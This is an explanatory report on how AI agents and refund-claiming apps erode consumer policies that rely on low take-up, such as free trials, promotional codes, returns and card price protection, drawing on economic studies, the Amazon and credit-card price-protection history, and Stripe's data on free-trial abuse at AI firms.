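# AI Agents and Generous Consumer Policies That Rely on Few People Claiming

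## What is a lenient policy, and why does it depend on few people using it to the full?

A lenient policy is an offer whose terms allow far more use than the firm expects customers to make of it. Common examples in consumer markets are free returns, free trials, promotional codes, price matching and goodwill refunds. A firm can afford such an offer because many of the people entitled to it never claim, or claim only part of it. The take-up rate is the share of entitled customers who claim. The hassle cost, which is the time, effort and embarrassment of claiming, keeps this rate low.

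AI agents make claiming less of a hassle. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines them as systems that run on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, and have some autonomy and access to tools. This definition includes ordinary consumer chatbots, since most can now search the web. An agent acting for a shopper can read the small print, watch prices, track deadlines, fill in forms and write to customer service. The shopper only has to give a one-sentence instruction, or none once the agent has standing permission. Automated claiming is when software or an AI agent finds and claims every benefit that a lenient policy allows its user.

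### The five kinds of policy

Returns are the most familiar lenient policy. A shopper orders the same shoes in two sizes, keeps the pair that fits and sends the other back at the shop's expense. A streaming service offers a one-month free trial, then starts billing unless the customer cancels. A promotional code takes, say, 10% off a furniture order when the buyer enters it at checkout.

Price matching covers two promises. Under a price-match guarantee, an electronics shop sells a television at a rival's lower price if the customer points it out. Under a price-drop refund, the shop or the customer's card issuer pays back the difference if the television gets cheaper within a few weeks of purchase. Shops call this a price adjustment, and card issuers call it price protection.

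Goodwill refunds usually have no published terms. For example, a food delivery company might give a $5 credit to a customer who complains that her dinner arrived cold, even though the company owes her nothing.

Full use costs the firm money in different ways depending on the policy. Each return, code, price claim or goodwill credit is a direct cost. A free trial costs little to supply, and the loss is mostly income the firm would otherwise have earned. The firm counts on some subscribers liking the service enough to pay and on others forgetting to cancel, so it earns nothing from a person who cancels on the last free day.

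### From ordinary use to fraud

Customers can use the same offer, such as a free month of streaming, in very different ways. One customer tries the service to find out whether she enjoys it, which is use for the offer's purpose. Another knows from the start that he will never pay, watches the one series he wants and cancels on day 29, which is maximal use within the terms. If he then opens a second account under another email address, although the terms allow one trial per customer, he is evading a stated limit. If he instead lets the trial run into a paid subscription, watches for another fortnight and then tells the company that the service never worked, he is making a false statement to get his money back.

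Maximal use is the grade people disagree about. Evasion breaks a rule and false statements are lies, so both were clearly wrong before AI. The man who cancels on day 29 has broken no rule and told no lie, so the firm can only object that it never meant the offer for him. Most truthful automated claiming is maximal use, because an agent told to collect everything its user is allowed to claim will do so whether or not the user fits the offer's purpose.

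The line between the grades depends on the wording of each offer. UC Davis, publicising research by its marketing scholars, gave prom dresses and video cameras as examples of goods that people use and then return for a refund. Returning a dress after one party is maximal use if the shop takes back anything for any reason, but if the shop accepts only unworn goods, a customer who returns the dress as unworn is deceiving it. Goodwill refunds have hardly any written terms, so the grade depends almost entirely on whether the customer's account of what happened is true.

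### Why firms promise more than they expect to give

The most obvious reason to offer a lenient return policy is to reassure buyers. A buyer who pays for a product without handling it first takes a risk, and the policy shifts part of that risk to the seller. Newberry and Zhou (2024), in *The Effects of Return Policies in E-commerce*, studied tablet computers sold in late 2014 on Tmall, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. A lenient policy might attract buyers because it insures them against a bad purchase, or because it may signal that the seller is a good one. They found that insurance accounted for about 80% of the value of the policies they observed. They also estimated that each returned tablet cost the seller about $259, slightly more than the average selling price. Because most buyers kept their tablets, the expected cost was only about $17 per tablet sold.

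The broadest evidence on returns comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016), in *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions*, pooled 21 papers and sorted leniency into five dimensions:

- time, meaning how long the customer has to return the item;
- money, meaning a full or a partial refund;
- effort, such as keeping receipts and tags or filling in forms;
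- scope, meaning which goods qualify, for instance whether sale items do;
- exchange, meaning cash or store credit.

Overall, leniency raised purchases more than returns, as a generous shop hopes it will, but the effects varied by type of leniency. Leniency on money and effort raised purchases, while leniency on scope raised returns. Longer deadlines and cash refunds were associated with fewer returns. According to *Don't cut the tags off yet* (2016), a news release on the study, a full refund within 30 days is more likely to affect what people buy, while an 80% refund within 60 days is more likely to affect what they send back.

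Freling suggests that longer deadlines reduce returns through the endowment effect, in which people grow attached to things they have had for a while, as Magelssen (2016) reports in *Study examines return policy effect on consumer behavior*. Forgetting to return things would produce much the same pattern. The difference matters once an agent tracks the dates, because a shopper who has grown fond of a coat will keep it anyway, while one who had forgotten about it will get a reminder shortly before the deadline and send it back. The pooled studies cannot show which explanation is right because they all predate shoppers with agents.

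Shops already offer less lenient return policies where full use would hurt them. In *Return policies and the optimal level of "hassle"*, Davis, Hagerty and Gerstner (1998) modelled how difficult shops make returns. They predicted easy returns when customers cannot get the product's benefit quickly, when the shop can sell other things to customers making returns, or when returned goods keep much of their value. Data from a range of stores supported these predictions. Of the 131 stores they surveyed around Sacramento, fewer than 10% took goods back unconditionally and none refused all returns on regular stock, so most had settled on a moderate amount of hassle.

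Firms use free trials and first-order codes to win new customers. They give up money on the first month or order and hope to earn it back on later ones, but they may instead be giving discounts to people who would have bought anyway. *Do Coupons Expand or Cannibalize Revenue?* tested which of these happens at restaurants that issued electronic coupons, and found that offering a coupon increased demand while the promotion ran. A firm's longer-run return depends on how many new customers come back, and an agent that starts every trial and cancels it on schedule brings in many who never do.

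### Discounts for people who take trouble

Coupons and codes can also let a firm charge different customers different prices for the same thing, which economists call price discrimination. Narasimhan (1984), in *A Price Discrimination Theory of Coupons*, argued that shoppers weigh the saving from a coupon against the effort of using it, and that their decision depends largely on the value of their time. In Narasimhan's model, coupon users respond more strongly to price than non-users, so a manufacturer can give price-sensitive shoppers a lower price without giving it to everyone.

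Suppose two customers want the same pan. The busy one would pay up to $10 and would need to save $3 to make up for the effort of using a coupon. The thrifty one would pay up to $8 and would need to save only 40 cents. If the shop charges $10 and offers a $2.50 coupon, the busy customer pays full price and the thrifty one pays $7.50, for a total of $17.50. A single price would bring in at most $16, from selling both pans at $8. But if both customers have an agent that finds the coupon, using it takes them no effort, so both pay $7.50 and the total drops to $15. The shop would then earn more by withdrawing the coupon and charging everyone $8, which brings in $16.

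Field evidence supports the idea that hassle can sort people in this way. Marshall, in *Hassle Costs and Price Discrimination*, used records from a supermarket chain in a developing country, where cola in refillable bottles could cost over 20% less than the same cola in disposable ones. To get the lower price, customers had to bring back an empty bottle or buy a new refillable one. Price-sensitive customers minded this inconvenience less. When Marshall simulated removing the refillable bottles, the retailer's profit fell by 4.21% and customers' welfare by 12.61%, mostly because people who lost the cheap option stopped buying. Software can't return bottles for customers, so the study does not describe automated claiming directly, but it suggests that both customers and the firm can lose when a cheap but tiresome option disappears.

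Online promotional codes fit the sorting account less well. In *Buy Baits and Consumer Sophistication*, Rodemeier (2020) ran an experiment on more than 600,000 visitors to the website of a large European furniture retailer. Some visitors got 10% off automatically. Others were offered the same discount but had to copy a code from another page of the site and paste it in at the checkout. The discount reached 88% of buyers when it was automatic and 53% when they had to enter the code. (Technical faults, and buyers who used a gift card instead, kept the automatic figure below 100%.) A reminder at the checkout raised redemption to between 63% and 68%, still about 20 to 25 points below the automatic figure.

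Rodemeier wanted to know whether shoppers foresaw this. A reminder made them somewhat more likely to buy, which suggests they knew they might forget, but they did not foresee the hassle, since they bought about as often with a code they had to paste as with an automatic discount. Rodemeier puts the hassle cost at about €20 per person. That figure deserves some caution because, unlike the gap between 88% and 53%, it comes from a model of shoppers' choices. The discount was also typically worth less than €10, given a median order of €96 in the automatic group, yet over half the buyers in the code group claimed it.

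He also looked for signs of sorting and found few. Shoppers from richer and poorer regions responded similarly to price, although regional income is a crude measure and he may have missed other differences. He concludes that such codes are profitable mainly because people misjudge the effort involved. In the working paper, they are 150% more profitable than an automatic discount of the same size. Costa, in *The Rebate Pitfall*, gives a figure of 130% for the 2025 journal version.

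Laboratory evidence supports this. Tasoff and Letzler (2014), in *Everyone believes in redemption*, asked people how likely they were to post a form that would earn them a payment. Their expectations exceeded the actual rate by 49 percentage points. Telling people how few others had posted the form, or reminding them of the deadline, narrowed the gap by 7 or 8 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Making the task easier narrowed it by 26 points. But effort does not explain every failure to claim. *Incorporating a "Better" Behavioral Bias for Both Consumers and Firms* examined a credit card whose holders often failed to spend their rebates, even though doing so took no effort. An agent can help with either problem, because it can do the work and notice that there is something to claim.

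Narasimhan and Rodemeier give different explanations of why a discount code is worth more to a firm than a plain discount. Narasimhan's is that the people who skip the code have better uses for their time and lose little, while Rodemeier's is that they expected to get the discount and did not. Both may be true of different customers in the same shop. Whether anyone should regret the end of this arrangement depends heavily on which explanation applies.

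### Effort as a filter for need

Hassle can also direct help to the people who would gain most from it. The classic treatment of this idea, Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), concerns welfare programmes. It uses the word "ordeal" for a pure burden that an applicant must bear to qualify for help. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10, and the agency cannot tell them apart. If an ordeal takes 11 units from each person who applies, the first still applies, for a net gain of 89, and the second does not. Although the burden itself helps nobody, Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that it can be worth imposing because the agency can then give more to the people who need it.

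A goodwill refund works similarly. The delivery company cannot check whether the dinner arrived cold, but it can reason that few people would spend twenty minutes on a help line without a real complaint. If an agent makes the complaint, the cost of 11 in Nichols and Zeckhauser's example falls to nearly zero, both applicants come forward, and the company learns nothing from the request.

The effort of claiming was never a very precise filter. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, a study of a cash-transfer programme in Indonesia, notes that a rich applicant loses more money from an hour of waiting but a poor one may lose more wellbeing, so in theory an ordeal could deter the people the programme is meant to help. Similarly, a shop's refund process may deter a nurse on night shifts who has a strong claim but no time to sit on hold, but not a retired bargain hunter who has a trivial complaint and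 plenty of time.

### Friction that holds a system up

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turns the common element in these explanations into a general argument in *Levels of Friction* (2025). He ranks activities by how hard they are to do, from automatic, to legal and easy, to available but annoying, and finally to physically impossible. Current AI, he argues, makes many annoying tasks easy or close to automatic. This is usually welcome, but some friction is "load bearing", meaning that people built a system on the assumption that few would go to the trouble. When the trouble disappears, the system breaks or has to change.

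His examples of activities that people could exploit by acting ruthlessly and at scale include promotional deals and generous return policies. He also lists arrangements that give people money or goods in exchange for putting up with friction. These include discounts for customers who work out how to get them, free samples, introductory credit card offers at 0% interest, and refunds that a firm can grant on trust because asking for one is a nuisance.

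Mowshowitz thinks friction is bad by default, and he would happily let AI deal with his own chores. Where a system does need some friction, he would prefer a payment to wasted time, because a payment at least benefits whoever receives it.

The argument is hard to fault as a description of how lenient policies work, and the gap between 88% and 53% in Rodemeier's experiment is close to a direct measurement of how much one such policy depends on friction. The argument is less helpful for deciding whether these policies should be preserved. Friction that lets a shop trust its customers' complaints supports something most people would want to keep. There is less reason to protect a retailer's margin when it depends on friction that lets the retailer advertise 10% off to people who will not receive it.

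### An invented shop

An example shows how much a promise can depend on few customers claiming. A hypothetical shop sells 100,000 items a year and promises to refund the difference if an item's price falls soon after purchase. This happens to 15% of the items, which fall by $12 each, so 15,000 purchases a year qualify. The promise makes customers more willing to buy, and the extra sales bring in $40,000 of profit before refunds.

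If *G* is that extra profit, *N* the number of qualifying purchases, *d* the refund on each and *t* the take-up rate, the promise is worth *G* − *N* × *d* × *t* to the shop. It breaks even when *t* = *G* / (*N* × *d*), which here is 40,000 / 180,000, or about 22%.

| Take-up rate | Claims | Cost of refunds | Net result for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | $7,200 | $32,800 gain |
| About 22% | 3,333 | $40,000 | Nil |
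| 50% | 7,500 | $90,000 | $50,000 loss |
| 90% | 13,500 | $162,000 | $122,000 loss |

The promise is one of the better things the shop does when the claim rate is 4%, but a serious mistake when the rate is 90%, even though the wording is the same and every claim is honest. If customers with agents claim 90% of the time and everyone else still claims 4% of the time, the promise stops being profitable once about 21% of customers have an agent. The 90% rate is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a benefit that takes no effort to get, given that 88% of buyers received Rodemeier's automatic discount.

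The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the promise brings in $40,000 however many shoppers claim. Shoppers who know they will get the refund should value the promise more, and some may switch to the shop because of it. But to break even at 90% take-up, the promise would have to bring in $162,000, about four times as much. The calculation also leaves out any effect a price promise has on competition between shops.

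### What an agent changes

The move from 4% to 90% changes only the number of entitled people who claim. This is the simplest effect of an agent, and apps that filed automatically for price-drop refunds were already producing it in the 2010s. Easier procedures alone can increase demand. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services that led to a 33% rise in reports. A simulation in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) suggests what happens when software also carries out the task. Language models played the customers in a car rental market, where each rental came with an extra charge that the customer could cancel online in two minutes, before a deadline stated deep in the contract. The simulated customers opened the terms on about 82% of days but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. They cancelled in time on 97% of rentals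 when they had an assistant with authority to act, and on 93% when the assistant could only advise. Real people read terms far less often. Huang and Xiao cite field tracking in which between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers opened a software licence, so a human customer would probably need help finding the clause as well as acting on it.

An agent can also press each claim harder. Schmitz and colleagues, writing about government offices, distinguish a rise in the number of requests from a rise in the complexity of each one. They collected 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand to AI. In almost all of them, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. The retail equivalent is a complaint that sets out the facts in order and cites the firm's own policy, followed by a courteous reply if the firm first refuses. Suppose that everyone who claims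 a refund from the invented shop also has an agent ask, truthfully, for some compensation for the trouble, and that the shop gives $5 on average. Each claim now costs $17, and the promise breaks even at 2,353 claims, or under 16% take-up. A cap on the number of claims would not reduce the cost of each one. Goodwill refunds are the most exposed, since the amount depends on how well the customer argues.

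Finally, people may buy different things because they know that claiming will be easy. Freling described a mild version to Magelssen, in which a shopper sees a sale item, thinks it good value, and buys it knowing that it can go back if the colour or fit is wrong. Newberry and Zhou noticed that Tmall buyers with a right of return paid less attention to price, and compared this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. An agent that handles every return and refund should strengthen the effect, because buyers no longer have to allow for the chance that they will never get round to claiming. In the invented shop, a customer who used to wait for the sales might buy today and leave the agent to collect the difference. If that raised the share of purchases that qualify from 15% to 20%, refunds at 90% take-up would cost $216,000. Some of those customers would be new, and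 their purchases would add to the $40,000, but others would be regulars who had merely moved their shopping to the week before a price cut.

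## What happened when apps automated price-drop refunds?

Price-drop refunds have the longest history of automated claiming of any lenient policy. In 2005, if Amazon lowered its price for an item within 30 days of purchase, it refunded the difference to customers who noticed and asked. That December, Consumerist's *Free Service* (2005) recommended a website called Amazon Credits You. Users entered what they had bought, and the site emailed them a link for claiming the refund when a price fell.

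Amazon ended the guarantee on 1 September 2008. Consumerist's *Amazon Ends Post-Order Price Guarantee* (2008) reproduced an email in which the company refunded one customer $5.78 and told him it no longer gave discounts when prices changed after a purchase. Amazon gave no reason, and Consumerist guessed that the weak economy was the cause. The tracking site may have had nothing to do with the decision. The email helps explain a later dispute, because Amazon kept paying such refunds for years after it stopped promising them.

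Card issuers' price protection usually covered lower prices at other shops as well as at the original seller. Citi's version, Price Rewind, also did some of the searching. Citi (2013) told customers that it would check hundreds of retailers' websites for a lower price on purchases they registered. The price had to fall by at least $25 within 30 days, and customers still had to remember to register each purchase.

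### Apps that filed the claims

Paribus, an American start-up launched in 2015, handled the whole refund claim for customers. According to My Money Blog, whose author signed up, a new user gave Paribus an Amazon password, a credit card number and access to an email account. The software searched the inbox for receipts from 18 shops, including Amazon, Target, Walmart and Gap, and tracked the prices of the items on them. When a price fell within a shop's time limit, the software emailed the shop from the customer's address to ask for the difference. The shop usually credited the original payment card. Paribus charged 25% of the refund to the card on file, and nothing if there was no refund.

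Earny worked in much the same way and took the same 25%. Its founders had the idea after one of them paid $129 for a blazer and found it a few weeks later for about half the price. His card offered price protection, but it took him two weeks to get his $65 back, the founders told PYMNTS in *An API-Based Cure For Post-Purchase Blues?*. The app launched on 5 May 2016, according to PYMNTS's *Meet Earny*.

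Most of the refunds were small. Earny's chief executive, Oded Vakrat, put the average at $7 in PYMNTS's *Earny Debuts New Way To Save With Citi, Chase*, which left the customer $5.25 after the fee. Few people would track a price for weeks and write to customer service for that. Stewart (2018), in *Price Protection*, lists some of his own refunds from Earny: $1.00 on a book, $5.97 on air filters and, less typically, $60 on a $200 smartpen. He could have kept the full refunds by claiming them himself, but he admits he would not have bothered.

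The apps still involved some hassle. Several readers of My Money Blog balked at giving them a password and access to an inbox, and some set up a second email account just for receipts. But users only had to sign up once, and every later claim took no effort.

### Amazon stops making exceptions

Earny told the Los Angeles Times, in *As apps make it easier to seek refunds, Amazon limits its reimbursement*, that Amazon began rejecting its claims two days after the app came out. PYMNTS's *Is Amazon Ready To Up The Ante On Dynamic Pricing?* also dates the change to 7 May. From then on, Amazon refunded price drops only on televisions. Vakrat said Amazon accounted for about 30% of Earny's business, while CBS News' *Want an adjustment if a price drops?* repeats a TechCrunch report that about half of Earny's refunds came from Amazon.

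Amazon denied that it had changed its policy. A spokeswoman told CBS News that customers who had got refunds in the past had "received an exception". The 2008 email supports her wording, because Amazon had withdrawn the written guarantee and anything it paid afterwards was a goodwill refund. But its staff routinely paid shoppers who asked within seven days, and Retail Dive concluded that Amazon had made these exceptions "on a consistent basis". Customers and two start-ups had come to rely on them.

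Earny is unlikely to have cost Amazon much in two days. Paribus is a more likely cause. It had been filing claims for more than a year and, by its own count, had over 700,000 users when American Banker's *Capital One Adds to Its Growing List of Fintech Deals* reported its sale later in 2016. Amazon objected to the apps on one ground, telling the news site Recode that customers should not share their account passwords. That would justify turning the apps away, but it does not explain why Amazon also refused people who claimed for themselves. CIO's *Amazon stops offering refunds for after-purchase price drops* (2016) traces their complaints to early May.

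Amazon may have had other motives. Retail Dive points out that refunding every drop interferes with a pricing system that constantly changes prices. TNW's *Amazon will no longer give you price adjustment refunds (except for TVs)* (2016) reported that Amazon had also tightened its returns policy in India, excluding phones, laptops and cameras. Given the timing, the apps probably contributed to the decision, but Amazon has not publicly confirmed it.

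When Amazon refused a refund, a customer could still buy the item again at the lower price and return the first one, a tactic DealNews was still recommending in 2026. If the return is free, Amazon loses the price difference anyway and also has to handle the returned parcel.

### The card issuers pull back

The apps could also claim from banks. Paribus was developing a card price protection product when Capital One, itself a card issuer, bought it in October 2016, according to The Paypers. At the end of that year, Earny began filing claims with Citi and Chase. This got around Amazon's refusal, because the customer's bank now paid the difference when a price dropped on Amazon.

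Part of the card industry welcomed the idea. Earny started at a hackathon (a programming contest) run by Mastercard, and by October 2017 Mastercard was offering the service to people with cards from Bank of America, Capital One, Chase, Citi and other banks. Vakrat argued that refunds build loyalty, and said customers who got one through Earny were three times as likely to buy from the same shop again. That figure is weak evidence for this, since people who shop somewhere often are also more likely to get a refund there.

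Citi made more than 575,000 Price Rewind refunds in 2017, worth $18.7 million, or about $33 each, according to The Points Guy's *Explosion in Claims Force Changes to Credit Card Price Protection Policies* (2018). Over the next two years, all three large issuers below withdrew price protection.

| Issuer | Limits in early 2018 | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | $500 an item, $2,500 a year | Ended the benefit on most cards on 1 June 2018 and on the rest on 26 August | Retiring "lesser used benefits" |
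| Citi | $500 a claim, $2,500 a year | Cut the limits to $200 and $1,000 on 29 July 2018, then ended the benefit on 22 September 2019 | "Sustained low usage" |
| Discover | $500 an item, $2,500 a year | Ended the benefit on 31 October 2018 | "Prolonged low usage" |

Chase's limits and June date come from AwardWallet, and the August date comes from Consumer Reports. Frequent Miler's *Citi kills Price Rewind on 9/22/19* lists Citi's changes in order.

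Accounts of Discover seem to conflict because the company changed course during 2018. Early in the year it dropped five other card benefits but kept price protection. In May The Points Guy suggested that the benefit was fairly safe from the apps, because Discover customers had to phone before making a claim. But by August Discover had told Consumer Reports that it would end price protection in October, so the phone requirement had delayed the end by a few months at most. *Discover is eliminating another credit card benefit in 2018* gives the exact date.

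### Where price protection survives

Chase confirms in *What is credit card price protection and how does it work?* that none of its cards now offers price protection. Capital One, which bought Paribus, still does. Its benefits guide for personal World Elite Mastercards includes price protection for purchases from 1 April 2026, as does the equivalent guide for business cards, which applies from 1 July 2026. Other cards also offer it, some without an annual fee, according to AwardWallet.

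BestCards gives the limits on Capital One's personal cards as four claims a year and $250 a claim, within 120 days of purchase, so the bank pays each cardholder at most $1,000 a year, the same as under Citi's reduced limits. The four-claim limit makes the benefit nearly useless to an app that collects small refunds, since four at Earny's average would total $28. It hardly affects a person who claims by hand once or twice a year for a laptop or a washing machine. FinanceBuzz's *These 5 Credit Cards Still Offer Price Protection (For Now!)* lists higher limits for the business cards, $500 an item and $2,500 a year, but a shorter window of 60 days.

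### Did the apps cause the cuts?

Many writers on credit cards assumed that the apps caused issuers to cut price protection. The Points Guy blamed "the bots", which had sent issuers claims for as little as 42 cents. Experian's *What Is Price Protection and Which Credit Cards Offer It?* says only that the cuts coincided with automated claiming and a spike in claims. The best direct evidence is a remark in Business Insider by an unnamed senior employee of a major issuer, who called the growth in claims "explosive" and said "it wasn't like this" a couple of years earlier.

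Stewart's experience shows how the apps could have had this effect. He had claimed by hand no more than a couple of times in several years, because the process was complicated and he did not track prices after buying. With Earny, he was on course to get back about $300 in 2018. He thought Chase had made a mistake, because he would now move his $4,000 a year of Amazon spending to another card, which he estimated would cost Chase $60 to $100 a year. But if Chase had been paying most of the $300, it would save more in refunds than it lost on his Amazon spending. It would also still collect the card's $450 annual fee, because he planned to keep the card.

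The banks said the opposite, that too few people used the benefit. Use can grow fast and still be low. Citi had paid 575,000 refunds in a year, but *Citigroup Kills Some Card Perks as It Unveils New Reward Options* (Surane, 2019) describes it as the world's largest card issuer, so those refunds could have gone to a small fraction of its cardholders. Many of the others may not have known they had the benefit. A survey quoted in *What the Loss of Credit Card Price Protection Means for Consumers* (2018) found that 52% of cardholders knew little or nothing about their cards' extra features. A bank gains few customers from a benefit that most of them have never heard of, and even a modest rise in claims can then make the benefit unprofitable. The invented shop's promise likewise became unprofitable long before most customers claimed.

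The cuts to other benefits are harder to blame on apps. Discover ended car rental and flight accident insurance, Chase dropped cover for lost luggage, and Citi ended free trip insurance on the same day it ended price protection. Paribus and Earny did not file claims for any of these. Surane reports that banks had spent years competing on rewards and were starting to focus on profit. The banks would probably have trimmed price protection anyway, though perhaps later or by less.

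Discover's decision also weakens the case against the apps. Doctor of Credit points out that the apps could tell a Discover customer that a claim was available but could not complete it. Discover should therefore have had less automatic filing than Citi or Chase, yet it ended the benefit a year before Citi did. One possible explanation is that the customers who claimed the most were moving to whichever cards still had the benefit. Stewart planned to do this when Chase dropped it, and each withdrawal would have left the remaining issuers with more customers like him. Frequent Miler's simpler explanation for Citi, which would also fit Discover, is that an issuer has less reason to keep a benefit once its competitors have dropped theirs.

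Some of the cost came from resellers, who could claim refunds with or without an app. In Stewart's example, a reseller buys 100 irons on sale at $30 each. If the price then drops to $28, even on a single iron, the reseller can claim $2 on every one, or $200 in all, and still sell them at full price later. The annual limit determined how much a reseller could claim. Stewart puts it at $50,000 for one Chase card, far above the $2,500 that AwardWallet gives.

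Citi's first response, a yearly limit of $1,000 per customer, fits a problem with large claims better than a flood of small ones. A customer would need 143 refunds in a year to reach the limit at Earny's average of $7, and about 30 at Citi's own average of $33. The Points Guy wondered why no issuer had set a minimum claim or limited the number of claims, either of which would have stopped the 42-cent ones. The gap between the two averages also suggests that larger claims were the main expense. If half of Citi's refunds had been for $7, the other half would have averaged about $58 and made up nearly 90% of the money. This comparison is rough, because Earny's figure dates from when it was just starting to claim from banks, and card refunds may have been larger. Small claims also cost money to process.

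The apps probably made price protection more expensive when issuers already had reasons to cut it. The size of the increase is unknown because Citi's total covers one year and combines claims from apps, customers and Citi's own price search. The most useful evidence would be monthly claim records from before and after the end of 2016 that identify who filed each claim. If apps were the main cause, claims at Citi and Chase should have jumped when Earny connected to them, with a smaller rise at Discover. Records for each cardholder would show whether the money went to a few resellers or to thousands of people getting $7 at a time. The issuers' forecasts would show whether they had planned to drop the benefit before claims rose.

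## What is AI doing to free trials, promotional codes, returns and goodwill refunds?

Apps that filed for price-drop refunds did one job, and shops and banks could see them doing it. AI tools can now claim under every other lenient policy too, but the evidence about them is patchier. Most of it comes from companies that sell fraud prevention, which look for rule-breaking and profit when other firms worry about it.

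### How a free trial pays for itself

Forgetful customers can provide much of a free trial's income. Suppose 100 people try a streaming service that costs $10 a month, and serving them during the trial costs $1 each. Five like it and stay for a year, paying $600 in total. Ten others mean to cancel but forget, and each pays for five months before noticing, which brings in another $500. After the $100 cost of the trials, the service has made $1,000. If agents had cancelled on time for those ten, it would have made $500.

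Real services may depend on forgetting just as heavily. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studied ten popular American subscriptions using records from a large payment card network. When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the subscriber usually has to give the service the new details, which forces her to decide whether she still wants it. Cancellations jumped in those months at all ten services, so many people had apparently been paying for something they would have dropped earlier if they had thought about it. From the size of the jumps, the paper estimates that inattention raises a seller's revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to more than 200%. In a second version of the model, people know they are paying but find it a nuisance to cancel, and the average rises to 120%. An agent would deal with both the inattention and the nuisance of cancelling.

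These estimates treat the original group of subscribers as fixed, but people who know they will forget to cancel may refuse the trial. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) tested this on 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a European newspaper in 2018. Some were offered a trial that became a paid subscription unless they cancelled, and others were offered a trial that ended automatically. The auto-renewing offer drew 35% fewer subscribers during the trial period. Readers who had a subscription they did not want had about an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel it. If that chance stayed constant, they paid for between five and six unwanted months on average.

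The newspaper gained little from the auto-renewing offer. Over the trial and the following 20 months, it produced 23% fewer subscribers than the offer that didn't auto-renew. It brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader who saw it, but by month 16 the difference in revenue was no longer statistically significant.

If an AI agent reliably cancels auto-renewing trials, they work like trials that simply end. This should attract some people who are now too wary to sign up, but companies would lose the income from people who forget to cancel. The new users may bring in little revenue, though. Miller and colleagues estimate that a four-week trial of a newspaper persuaded only about 0.1% of the people who took it that the newspaper was worth its full price. A trial of an unfamiliar product might do better, since people have more to learn from it.

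Agents could also change how long trials last. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) models firms that have a reason to lengthen a trial because customers find a distant deadline harder to manage. But the customers know this about themselves, so a long trial puts some of them off. If an agent tracks the date, both effects should largely disappear, and the firm can choose a length that gives people time to judge the product.

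### Stripe's figures on trial abuse

Free trials are a different problem for AI companies, because every answer from a language model uses computing power that the company has to pay for. In Every's *‘AI & I’ with Emily Glassberg Sands*, the head of data and AI at the payments company Stripe described a large AI firm that spent $25 on computing for each free trial. Only 4% of trials led to a paid subscription, so the firm paid for 25 trials, or $625 of computing, to win one customer. At $20 a month, that customer would have to stay for more than 31 months to cover the cost of the trials.

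Sands said the vast majority of the firm's trial users were abusers who never meant to pay. Roberts (2026) reports in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc* that one Stripe client raised its conversion rate from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 by blocking fraudulent accounts. This may be the same firm, since 1 in 25 is 4%. At $25 a trial, the cost of winning a customer would fall from $625 to $75. If the firm turned away no real customers, it must have blocked 88% of its trials.

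The costs in the example are probably high. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, say that Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI businesses in two months, saving them an estimated $4.4 million in computing. That is $8 a trial, or $200 for each paying customer if 4% of trials convert.

Lin and Wang also report that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times more abusive trials from November 2025 to February 2026. Sands described smaller increases over six months, saying "fourfold" in the interview and "more than doubled" to Roberts in May. The periods differ, and Stripe gave none of the starting numbers. Some of the increase may come from better detection, because Stripe introduced a new model for spotting trial abuse around that time.

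Stripe's estimates of multi-account abuse, in which one person opens several accounts to claim the same benefit repeatedly, are just as hard to compare. Plushcap's *March 2026 Summaries* (2026) cites a Stripe post that put it at 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies from November to February. A speaker in Stripe's conference session *How AI changes the fight against fraud* put it at 14% of new accounts. Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, put it at more than one in six.

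Stripe described the share differently each time, though it may also have doubled within months. The speaker at the conference called the accounts "suspected", while Bakouch wrote that sign-ups were "linked to" such abuse. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports one in six *attempted* sign-ups, which would include those that Stripe blocked. Stripe's *Stop abuse across the customer lifecycle* describes the one in six as bad actors whom Stripe already knows, who need not have had an earlier account at the same firm. Roberts reports that Collison, Stripe's chief executive, attributed one in six sign-ups to token thieves. The 7.4% is best read as a narrower estimate for the winter and the one in six as a broader one for the spring, so the difference between them is not a reliable growth rate.

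Singh (2026), in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, repeats the one-in-six figure and urges companies to catch abusers at sign-up. Singh runs Stripe's business in South-East Asia, Greater China and South Korea. Stripe sells a fraud detector called Radar that does this, so it benefits when AI companies worry about abuse.

### When cancelling counts as abuse

Much of what Stripe detects is simply evasion of one-trial limits. According to the conference session, one user opened more than 86,000 accounts at a single AI company without making a legitimate payment. Others sell the access they take. *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (Papp, 2026) describes fraudsters who offer access to leading AI models at a tenth of the usual price.

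But Stripe's definition of abuse also covers some people who follow the rules. *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage* describes trial abusers as people who sign up with no intent to pay, "using prepaid cards or canceling immediately after access is granted". Consumer advisers often recommend cancelling immediately, because many services let a customer keep the trial until it ends. The newspaper in the experiment by Miller and colleagues did so, continuing access until the next billing date. Someone who cancels on the first day may only want to avoid being charged if she forgets to cancel later, and she can still subscribe if she likes the service. A sensible agent would also cancel immediately for her, since waiting until the last day only adds to the risk of an unwanted charge.

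Stripe's definition separates this customer from an abuser by intent, but a payment company cannot observe intent. It has to infer intent from signs such as the type of card, the device and the timing. Stripe warns against relying too much on the type of card. Many fraudsters use virtual cards, which have temporary numbers, but so do honest customers. Sands says virtual cards make up about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies.

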